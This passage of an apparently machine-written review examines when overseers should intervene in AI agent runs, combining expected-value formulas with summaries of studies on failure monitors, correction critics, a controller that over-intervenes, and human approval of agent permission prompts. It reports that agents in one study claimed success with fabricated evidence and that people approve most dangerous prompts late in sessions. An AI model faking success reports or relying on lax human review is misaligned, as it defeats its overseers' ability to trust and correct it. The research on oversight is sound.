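All the supervised agents were built on small models, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. A stronger agent would fail less often, so there would be fewer prefixes like A and B that a score doesn't distinguish. But GPT-5.4 might rescue a smaller share of the stronger agent's failures, since those tasks would be harder. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger. No person took over in any of the experiments.

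### Where the difference was small

Outside ALFWorld, the controllers that used all the features gained much less over failure-triggered rules:

| Task | Intervention | Regret, failure-triggered | Regret, all features | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Planner takes over | 0.506 | 0.110 | 0.396 (0.310 to 0.488) |
| ScienceWorld | Three correct steps, then the agent resumes | 0.245 | 0.169 | 0.076 (0.030 to 0.130) |
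| GSM8K | Same model answers again | 0.423 | 0.394 | 0.029 (0.006 to 0.053) |
| HotPotQA | Same model answers again | 0.436 | 0.417 | 0.019 (−0.020 to 0.061) |

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems, and HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several sources. In both, intervening meant having the model work out its answer again with a tool. The gain on HotPotQA is too small to distinguish from zero.

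A gain may be small because the failure score is already enough to choose the right action, or because the intervention is too weak for its timing to matter much. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second answer in their data with one that was always right and trained the controllers again. With one fixed type of controller, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotPotQA. This suggests the weak intervention had limited the gain on GSM8K.

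The result doesn't show that the failure score was missing information. If the intervention always works, its value is the same at every prefix, so the true probability of failure is enough to decide when to intervene. The remaining gain of 0.127 must come from how well each controller estimated that probability and acted on it. A developer who sees the same gap might close it by training a better failure predictor.

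The handoff cost also matters. On ScienceWorld, the gain disappeared when this cost was 0.20, but on ALFWorld the gain stayed positive for all 25 combinations of handoff cost and failure penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried.

### A critic that predicted well and did harm

Vasudev and colleagues used their critic, which had an AUROC of 0.94, to trigger corrections instead of handoffs. When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure. Each agent could take 15 actions and receive up to three interventions.

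They ran the same tasks with and without the critic. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | K | R (rescued) |
| **Succeeds alone** | D (disrupted) | S |

If there are N tasks in total, the agent's failure rate is p = (K + R)/N, the rescue rate is r = R/(K + R), and the disruption rate is d = D/(D + S). The change in the success rate is

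(R − D)/N = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × r > (1 − p) × d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, and hence the threshold from earlier:

p > d/(r + d).

With the figures from the ALFWorld pilot (r = 0.12, d = 0.56, p = 0.89), the threshold is 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82, and the predicted change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

The condition can't fail on the data that supplied r and d, because it only rearranges the counts. Testing it requires checking whether rates from the pilot predict the results on a larger set of tasks. On all 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time without help, so the pilot rates would predict an improvement of about 8 points. The actual improvement was between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the version of the critic. The pilot rates predicted the right direction but overestimated the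 size by a factor of about three or more. The predicted direction could easily have been wrong too, since a rescue rate of 7% instead of 12% would have raised the threshold to 89%.

The full results cover three agents and four versions of the critic, with either intervention and with or without temperature scaling. Changes are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Best change | Worst change |
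|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that may require web browsing and other tools. The evaluation here includes only 30 GAIA tasks, so the smaller changes on it could be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.1's losses on GAIA and HotPotQA are far too large to be chance. MiniMax-M2.1 is a large model, so large models can be fragile under correction too.

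The paper also gives total counts of rescues and disruptions on HotPotQA and GAIA, but they don't fit these results. For GLM-4.7, it reports 58 rescues and only 13 disruptions, which would be a clear net gain, but the model's average success rate didn't rise on either benchmark. The success rates are safer to rely on because the paper reports them separately for each repetition of the experiment.

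Most of the harm seems to have come from the corrections themselves. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. The best threshold gave 54%, and a rule against intervening in the first five steps gave 53%.

In every disrupted run that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent would have given the right answer within its first two steps. For example, when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent working alone immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo." With the critic, it received three interventions and answered in Chinese characters, which didn't count. Repeated interventions could also use up the agent's steps. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 3.3% of runs without the critic and 46.1% with it.

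A critic that predicted failure perfectly would have intervened only in runs that were going to fail, so it wouldn't have disrupted successful ones. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that this would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Most failing runs would still have failed, because the agents couldn't make good use of the correction. Running each task twice in full and picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, though this would have required a perfect judge. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern without perfect judges. With about the same number of steps, agents that finished a run and restarted if their confidence was low did better than agents that stopped to replan in the middle.

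### Where a failure score is enough

Suppose the only alternative to continuing is to quit. Quitting is worth zero at every prefix and continuing is worth 1 − 2p, so the overseer needs only the failure score. The score is also enough when the alternative is a helper whose chance of failure is the same at every prefix. Many systems that stop unpromising runs to save computation are close to the case where quitting is the only alternative. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reduced the number of steps by 13–26%.

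Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters on coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The monitor reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. They set its threshold to stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The monitor reduced the text processed by four agents by 14.6% to 20.4%, including one built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose internal workings it couldn't access. On Qwen3.6-27B, the reduction was 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule that only counted steps.

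Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks, so stopping 5% of its successful runs loses about 3.3 solved tasks per 100. In return, the monitor saves about 20 runs' worth of computing, which is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about six times the cost of a run.

The developer can instead use the savings for another attempt. Wang and colleagues tried this with a lower threshold, which stopped about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. When the agent started over from scratch, the success rate was 66.8%, almost the same as without the monitor. When the agent could see the code changes from the first attempt and choose whether to use them, the rate was 71.8%. The alarms were the same in both tests, so the five-percentage-point improvement came entirely from what happened after them.

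*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) suggests that starting from nothing helped so little because an alarm may only mean that the bug is hard. In the earlier example of two Django bugs, a score that reflected only difficulty was 0.9 for every run on the hard one. A fresh attempt at that bug would also fail 90% of the time, so restarting gains nothing and wastes the work so far.

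A restart is a handoff in which the helper is the same agent starting over. If the agent's usual failure rate on the task is p0, the gain from restarting is 2(p − p0) − c. The overseer should therefore restart only when p exceeds p0 by more than c/2. A high p alone doesn't justify a restart, because p0 may be high too.

Current predictors seem to get little information from the run itself. Shi and Assunção examined 2,840 coding runs by seven models after 20 steps. A score based only on how many other models had failed at the same bug had an AUROC of 0.92. Simple predictors that read the run had about 0.62, and they added practically nothing once the bug's difficulty and the model were known. There is still plenty for a better predictor to detect, because in a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, luck from one attempt to the next accounted for 42% of the variation in results.

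If the alternative is a handoff to someone more capable, it matters less why p is high. With the usual payoffs, p and the helper's own failure probability q determine the values of continuing and handing off, so they always give the overseer enough information to choose among continuing, handing off and quitting. A company that already has a good failure score can therefore keep it and add an estimate of q. For cases A and B, that would mean recording whether the files the programmer needs still exist.

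## When interventions repeat or can wait

The expected gain measures how much better it is to step in now than to let the agent run to the end. An overseer who keeps watching can also let the agent take one more step and then decide again. If the expected gain from a handoff is positive, handing over now is better than never intervening. But waiting a step, and handing over only if the agent still needs help, may be even better.

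### Deciding again one step later

Let V(h) be the expected utility at prefix h if the overseer makes the best choice now and at every later step. If she can quit, hand over or wait, then

V(h) = max{0, Q_handoff(h), W(h)}, where W(h) = E[V(h′) | h].

Here h′ is the prefix after the agent's next step, and W(h) is the value of waiting for that step before choosing again. The definition is recursive because V at one prefix depends on V at the next. At the end of a run, V is the payoff, so in principle she can work backward from there, as Zhou and colleagues did to place their checkpoints.

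She should hand over now only if Q_handoff(h) is above both zero and W(h). If she waits, she can still choose never to intervene, so W(h) is at least Q_continue(h). A handoff that is worse than continuing is therefore also worse than waiting, but one that is better than continuing may still be worse than waiting.

Suppose that a coding agent has run into a build error. A programmer who takes over now would succeed 90% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.75. After one more step, the agent will either have recovered, in which case it is certain to succeed, or be stuck, in which case it is certain to fail. The two are equally likely. Continuing to the end is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so handing over now has an expected gain of 0.75. Whether she should do it depends on how well she could still rescue a stuck agent one step later:

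| | Late handoff succeeds 90% of the time | Late handoff succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice if the agent is stuck | Hand over, worth 0.75 | Quit, worth 0 |
| Wait one step | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

She should wait in the left column and take over at once in the right column, although the gain over continuing is 0.75 in both. Waiting and taking over at once are equally good when a late handoff is worth 0.5, which requires a success rate of 0.775.

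In the left column, waiting adds 0.125, all of it from the half of runs in which the agent recovers. If she had intervened in those runs, she would have failed on 10% of them. Avoiding these failures adds 0.1, and saving her time adds 0.025.

Waiting is worth 0.875 only if she can see after the step whether the agent is stuck. Suppose that trouble is visible in a share v of the stuck runs and never appears in the others. If she waits and takes over only when she sees trouble, the expected utility is

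0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v × 0.75 − 0.5 × (1 − v) = 0.875v.

This is above 0.75 only if v is above 6/7, or about 86%. The agent's next step is therefore a source of information in Howard's sense.

She can use the same comparison to decide how long to wait. Suppose that a stuck agent recovers with probability r at each step, and that the value of a handoff falls from 0.75 to 0.72 over the next step. Waiting for that step, then handing over if the agent is still stuck, is worth r + (1 − r) × 0.72. This beats handing over now if r is above 0.03/0.28, or about 11%. If most recoveries happen quickly, r starts high and then falls, so she should give the agent a few steps and then take over.

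The medical system in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* also compares deferring to the clinician now with waiting. Either way, the machine and the clinician each make some of the later decisions. The method penalizes deferring, and the system defers less often when the penalty is higher.

When a trip agent is about to click "pay", waiting one step means buying the ticket.

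### When a run is past recovery

How long an overseer can wait depends on how quickly a mistake becomes permanent. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Failure as a Process* using Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that automated tests grade by the final state of the machine. They collected runs by seven models, each working in three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations for 1,184 failed runs. Human annotators worked from these drafts to mark, in each run, the decisive error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one.

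Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign came around step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. HiSentinel, by a separate group, cites this timing as a reason to judge an action before it runs.

The opportunity to intervene was usually shorter than the five steps between the first two medians. Measured within each run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point where recovery was no longer possible was one step. About 39% of the errors left no gap, while 44% left at least three steps and 20% left more than ten.

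In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong directory, and it then wrote every page there. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the directory wasn't a repository.

Zhao and colleagues state that "past recovery" means they didn't observe the agent recovering, not that recovery was impossible. A programmer who looked at step 23 could probably have moved the finished pages into the repository in a few minutes. The study measures when the agent's chance of success runs out, but the break-even of 0.775 depends on the helper's chance. If an agent has overwritten the only copy of a file, it and the helper lose their chances at the same time, but if it has put good work in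 the wrong place, a late handoff may be almost as good as an early one.

The timing also comes only from failed runs. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Together with the failed runs, that makes about 1,617 runs that went wrong somewhere, and about 27% of them still succeeded. An overseer who took over at every error would have interrupted those successful runs too. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2025, and newer agents may recover more often.

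Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Error messages and other signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. But the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs, and in only 37% of the failed ones before the chance to recover was lost. An overseer could therefore watch for an agent that ignores an error message, or one whose repair has gone well past five steps. Zhao and colleagues found these patterns in finished runs and didn't test them as rules for stepping in.

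They did test whether a monitor could catch failures in time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read prefixes from 600 runs, half of them successful, and judged whether each run was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures while the run could still recover. Its overall detection rate was 18.2% when it knew only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. Having the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%.

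With v = 0.288, waiting for an alarm in the earlier example would be worth 0.875 × 0.288 = 0.25, even if there were no false alarms. Taking over at once is worth 0.75. A person may notice more than this monitor did, but she would have to notice about three times as much before waiting became the better choice.

She also can't count on the agent to report that it is stuck. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually after that point.

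These results favour stepping in early, but Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first few steps. Their advice concerns a different kind of intervention. Their critic corrected agents that were easily disrupted, so acting early did harm, while waiting did little. When the share of successful runs that corrections ruin is larger than the share of failing runs they rescue, Vasudev and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and choosing among completed attempts. This works only if the overseer can discard a bad attempt, as she can with a wrong answer to a trivia question but not with the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

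When an agent makes an error, the overseer most needs to know how likely the agent is to fix it unaided. Duan and colleagues found that this likelihood differs between models, so their predictor combines an assessment of the current error with what it has learned about how that model recovers. Its improvement over other methods was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simply asking a language model already worked fairly well.

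Human judgment may not provide a reliable standard for the right moment either. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, three trained annotators followed the same written guidelines and agreed on when to intervene only slightly more often than chance. The paper suggests collecting many people's judgments and treating the right time as a distribution. If annotators aren't told what to compare intervening with, one may assume that nobody will check the agent again and another that someone will check it at the next step, so they could disagree and both be right under their own assumptions.

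### Saving an intervention for later

An overseer may also wait because she can't step in as often as she would like. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies limited interventions in chess. The roles are reversed there, with a person playing and a program that can replace some of the person's moves.

The gain from replacing her move with move a in position s is

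Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s).

V_H(s) is her expected result if she plays on alone, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Q_H(s, a) is her expected result if the program plays a and she makes every later move. This is the expected gain with the player in the agent's place.

The move with the largest Δ may not be the objectively best one. The chess engine Stockfish picks the move that is best if perfect play follows. That move could start a complicated attack that a beginner will botch, when a simpler move would have given her a better chance of winning. Likewise, an elegant repair is a bad suggestion for a coding agent that can't carry it out.

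If the program can intervene only once, Q_H is exactly the right quantity, because the player makes all the later moves. Someone who knew how the whole game would go without help could use the intervention where Δ is largest. The program doesn't know this during the game, so it has to compare the gain from intervening now with the value of keeping the intervention for later. This is an *optimal stopping* problem, in which a decision-maker must take or pass up each chance before knowing the next one.

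For example, suppose that an overseer can correct an agent once, and that the gain at each decision point is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. At the last point, she should accept any gain. One point earlier, she should accept only a gain above 0.5, because that is what she can expect from the last one. With two points still to come, the minimum is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625,

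since the next gain has an even chance of being below 0.5, in which case she waits for the last point, and averages 0.75 otherwise. With nine points to come, the minimum is about 0.85. A gain of 0.6 is therefore too small to act on early in the run and large enough near the end, even though it is positive throughout.

When several interventions are possible, Q_H is no longer exact, because the program may replace some of the later moves too. The correct value of a move depends on the whole plan for intervening, which in turn depends on the values of the moves. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this circularity by using Q_H anyway and intervening whenever Δ exceeds a fixed threshold. They expect the approximation to work well when interventions are rare, since the player then makes most moves herself.

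They tested this with a model trained on 256 million positions from the chess site Lichess, which predicts a player's move and expected result at any skill level. For single interventions, they sampled 500,000 positions and simulated the rest of the game 64 times after each choice of move. The move with the highest Q_H did better than the player's own move and Stockfish's at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than two percentage points for weak players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for strong players rated 2400.

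In simulations of full games with repeated interventions, the approximation worked only up to a certain rate of intervention, as expected. For players rated 800, choosing moves by Q_H beat choosing them with Stockfish even when the program could replace up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did so only up to about 5%. Above those rates Stockfish did better. If a strong engine makes most of the later moves, assuming strong play afterwards is more accurate than assuming play at the player's own level.

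Twenty people then played 600 games that began just after one chosen move. For players rated below 2000, Q_H's moves led to significantly better results than Stockfish's moves or ordinary human ones. For players rated between 2000 and 2400, Q_H's moves did no better than Stockfish's. The model had predicted a lead of at least 20 percentage points over Stockfish at every level, but the actual lead was more than 35 points for the weakest players and absent for the strongest. The researchers had picked positions where the model predicted a large lead, so the games show that the effect exists but don't measure its size in ordinary play.

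None of these experiments solved the timing problem. In the simulations of single interventions, the positions were random, and in the full games the threshold stayed the same throughout. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method for repeated interventions as a heuristic.

### A controller that intervenes too often

The approximation can fail badly when the intervention is on an AI agent. Liu and colleagues built a controller, SURE-Act, for agents in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent uses software tools and talks to a user. At each turn, SURE-Act chooses whether the agent will ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then writes the question or tool call. Here, an intervention redirects the agent for one turn.

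The training data were 3,115 outcomes, produced by branching at 1,036 decision points in 82 families of related tasks. An outcome's utility was 1 for success, minus the cost of the interaction, minus 1 for a critical error (an irreversible action without the required authorization). SURE-Act learned to predict success, cost and critical errors from the last twelve turns of the conversation, partly through the ranking loss discussed earlier.

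On held-out decision points, the controller beat the best fixed choice of action by about 0.01, while a perfect chooser would have gained 0.11. The controller's advantage held under each of three sets of labels, even though relabelling often changed which action was best. On 89 new task families, the controller had no advantage.

Liu and colleagues then used SURE-Act to guide an agent built on Qwen3-8B through complete tasks. It overrode the agent at 93% of decision points. These overrides lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.0707 compared with the agent alone, even though SURE-Act chose slightly better actions at single points.

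The labels don't cover repeated interventions. Each one gives the value of forcing an action for one turn and then letting the agent continue alone, but the controller overrode the agent again on the next turn. Suppose a trip agent is ready to pay, and checking the fare once more would raise its chance of success from 80% to 85%. The label for "look something up" gives the value of checking the fare and then paying on the next turn. A controller that follows this label orders a check, is in nearly the same position one turn later, and orders another. Because each check looks worthwhile by itself, the controller keeps ordering them and the agent never buys the ticket.

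To limit this, Liu and colleagues added a stopping rule. When SURE-Act proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it withdraws before the third one runs, and the agent finishes the task alone. The share of decision points with an override fell to 23%, and the score was 0.0344 higher than without the controller. They also varied the number of repeated proposals that trigger the rule:

| Repeats before stopping | Development tasks: overrides | Development tasks: change in score | New tasks: overrides | New tasks: change in score |
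|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.038 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.036 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31% | +0.035 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 44% | +0.012 | 42% | −0.007 |

The earlier the controller gave up, the better the result, especially on new tasks. To test whether its choices helped at all, Liu and colleagues compared it with a schedule that forced one fixed kind of action about equally often. SURE-Act scored 0.0197 higher, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0043 to 0.0437, and the interval in a repeat of the experiment also included zero. The gain may come as much from limiting the interventions as from choosing them well.

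The gain over the unaided agent is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues averaged it over 22 ways of dividing the same 82 families, so a few families can influence many of the results. When they resampled whole families to account for this, the interval for the gain ran from −0.0189 to 0.0804. On the new families, the average gain was 0.0216 with Qwen3-8B and 0.0575 with the smaller Qwen3-4B, and both intervals also included zero.

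SURE-Act also caused more critical errors in every test for which Liu and colleagues report them. On the development tasks, it raised the average progress score by 0.0564 and the critical error rate by 0.022. The extra errors would outweigh the extra progress if a critical error did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a completed task does good. This condition holds in the folder example, where a good deletion is worth +1 and a harmful one −3.

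SURE-Act's clearest advantage was over two question-asking rules that Liu and colleagues adapted from SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act. It scored 0.1506 and 0.1438 higher, and neither interval included zero. But each adaptation used only one decision rule from the original system, and both overrode the agent at every decision point, mostly to ask questions. SURE-Act, with its stopping rule, overrode the agent at 19% of decision points. Since SURE-Act also did worse than the unaided agent when nothing limited its interventions, a fairer test would give all three the same stopping rule.

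SURE-Act also did not learn when a question is useful. Liu and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of tasks with a missing fact. In one version of each pair, the agent could look the fact up in the environment, and in the other, only the user knew it. SURE-Act preferred looking it up in both versions of every pair.

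## Whether people intervene as the calculation assumes

Most of the worked examples assume that when a controller calls a person, she takes over at once and does as well as expected. In practice, she may miss the request, let the agent carry on after only a glance at the request, or take over without understanding what the agent has done.

### The person in the formula

Let n be the probability that she really takes over when the controller asks, q′ the probability that she fails from the state in which she finds the task, and c the utility lost by interrupting her. If she otherwise lets the agent carry on, a request is worth

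n × (1 − 2q′) + (1 − n) × Q_continue − c.

In case A, the coding agent will fail 82% of the time if it continues, and the programmer would succeed 90% of the time. If she takes over only 40% of the time and otherwise waves the agent on, the request is worth

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.64) − 0.05 = −0.114.

This is far below the 0.75 of a guaranteed handoff. It is still better than continuing (−0.64) but worse than quitting (0). Asking her is better than quitting only if n is above about 48%. An overseer who compared the request only with continuing would keep asking someone who took control 4% of the time.

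In case C, where the trip agent has reached the payment page, the same 40% is good enough. The request is worth 0.55, compared with 0.40 for letting the agent continue and zero for quitting.

The probability n depends on whether she notices the request and recognises that the agent needs help. Someone who notices 80% of requests and recognises the need for help in half of those has an n of 0.4.

She also needs time to work out what has happened. In case A, the agent has already taken twenty steps. If she skips the log and starts editing, her chance of success might fall to 70%, and n would have to be above 66% for the request to be better than quitting. If she reads the log first, she might keep her 90% but lose 0.15 in time and attention instead of 0.05, and n would have to be above 55%. If the agent keeps working while she reads, she may take over from a worse state than the one that prompted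 the request.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is hardest to handle. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an ATR-72 airliner that iced up near Chicago in 1994. The crew didn't know that the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged, as designed, and the aircraft rolled sharply. The surprised crew couldn't regain control. They might have done better had they taken over a few minutes earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already discussed how automation can expand problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them, including when the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

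### Comparing a person with an automated check

Engineers worked on a version of this calculation long before language-model agents existed. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each, as well as the prior probability of failure and the utilities of right and wrong decisions, which are the same whoever does the job.

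If p is the probability of failure, m the share of failures that a detector misses, and f the share of sound cases in which it raises a false alarm, the expected loss is

p × m × (loss from a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (loss from a false alarm).

The job should go to whichever has the smaller loss. Take the coding agent that wants to delete a folder. Approving a harmful deletion loses 3, and refusing a safe one loses 1. Suppose that a person misses 40% of harmful deletions and refuses 3% of safe ones, while an automated check misses 10% and refuses 20%:

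| Share of deletions that are harmful | Expected loss, person | Expected loss, automated check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.264 | 0.220 | Automated check |
| 5% | 0.089 | 0.205 | Person |

The automated check is better when more than about 16% of deletions are harmful. The person and the check are the same in both rows.

The calculation takes the four error rates as given. That is reasonable for fixed software working on the same kind of case, but a person's error rates can change with how many requests she has seen and how the screen presents them. A value of m measured in a short trial may therefore be wrong later the same day.

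The criterion also treats the person and the machine as alternatives, but an overseer often has a monitor that alerts them. *Systems with Human Monitors* models this arrangement as two detectors that receive partly correlated, noisy signals. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. The analysis shows that this setting doesn't give the best performance for the pair, which depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms.

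### Stalled progress

The expected gain can jump in a single step, for example when an agent overwrites a file, but people seem to respond to something that changes more slowly. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks, and they could take control whenever they liked. They controlled the robot for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded over 24 runs.

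The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every state and action. The gap in value between the robot's proposed action and the best one was almost the same just before a takeover as at other times, though it should have been larger if people were reacting to bad actions. The change in value over the preceding steps did differ, with people taking over after progress had levelled off or reversed.

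Part of this contrast may come from the setting. One of the robot tasks takes about 400 steps, so a single movement rarely matters much, and even an observer who noticed every bad movement might wait for several before intervening. A single command from a coding agent can matter far more. Eight people supervising robot arms are also weak evidence about programmers. But the pattern matches earlier findings that human corrections lag behind an agent's behaviour. A simulated supervisor that intervened when progress stalled also produced the same ranking of six learning methods as real people did.

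Waiting for a stall can be reasonable, because one bad action may be bad luck, while ten steps without progress suggest that the agent can't do the task. But waiting works badly when a serious error doesn't slow the agent down. An overseer who waited for a stall would have let the earlier agent write its whole website in the wrong directory.

The corrections were also worse than the calculation might assume. Compared with the best action from the same state, they lost more value than human demonstrations of the tasks did, and they didn't consistently improve the robot's position. A programmer's success rate on repairs she starts herself may therefore overestimate q′.

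### Different people, different interventions

The web sessions in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* show how much people differ. Twenty people each worked with an agent on ten standard tasks and ten they chose themselves. On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6.

The researchers grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, when they did so, and whether they gave control back:

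| Group | When they step in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, usually late | They tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | They alternate with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent finishes |
| Collaborative | Selectively, earlier | They return control to the agent |

The researchers chose the number of groups, and twenty people are too few to show how common each style is. Still, the same request would mean different things to these users. A "takeover" user would probably complete the booking herself, so her skill matters most. A "collaborative" user would make one correction, and the result would depend on what the agent did next. For a "hands-off" user, n may be close to zero.

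Some participants intervened because they discovered what they wanted by watching the agent. They asked it to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, perhaps because they hadn't thought to, then objected when they saw which one it was choosing. A screen that shows the agent's intermediate choices can therefore reveal preferences that people would not mention if asked a general question at the start.

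### Approving and interrupting in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people but records less about each decision. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

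Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users approving actions one at a time and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention. The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often, which is less reassuring. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if users paid the same attention.

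Neither interpretation gives a value for n. Estimating it would require counting all the times the user should have stepped in, including those she missed. Many of the interruptions had nothing to do with preventing failure. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had enough help to proceed or wanted to take the next step herself. Claude classified the interruptions, so these shares are approximate.

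In August 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measurement. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

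The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points and may partly reflect who received the most prompts. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing these prompts with its own automated check. Despite these limitations, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on such prompts to stop a dangerous command.

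In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't show that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they don't approve everything. A plan gives them more to disagree with, so attention alone doesn't explain the difference between the two rates.

These rates make a large difference in the folder example, where 20% of deletions are harmful and deleting without asking is worth 0.2. Suppose that the user refuses 3% of safe deletions. If she catches 17% of the harmful ones, following her answer is worth

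0.8 × 0.97 − 0.2 × 0.83 × 3 = 0.278,

so her answer adds 0.078, slightly more than the 0.05 lost by asking. If she catches 5%, her answer adds only 0.006. The agent should ask her early in the session but not late in it, although the deletion is just as dangerous.

### Predicting an intervention and deciding on one

A developer with records of interventions can train a model to predict when people will step in. The developer would still have to decide whether the agent should ask for help at those moments.

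The web-agent researchers trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Their best model was right at 85.3% of steps, compared with 23.9% before training. But people intervened at only about one step in seven, so a model that always predicted "no intervention" also scored 85.3%. The researchers therefore added a score for timing:

σ(correct − 0.2 × Σ d²) / σ(1).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term "correct" is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at the step where the user intervened and 0 otherwise, and each d is the number of steps by which a false alarm came too early.

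Suppose a trip agent selects the wrong date at step 7 and pays at step 9, and the user notices at step 10. A model that asks for help only at step 10 gets a perfect score of 1, even though the agent has already paid. A model that asks at both step 7 and step 10 gets about 0.42, and one that asks only at step 7, when the user could still fix the date for free, gets about 0.19. The training labels also mark step 7 as a moment to continue and step 10 as the moment to intervene, so learning this example better makes the model ask too late more reliably.

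A model trained to predict when people intervene can also copy their failures to intervene. The researchers excluded the hands-off group because its data contained no interventions to predict. A model trained on those users would learn never to ask, however often their agents failed.

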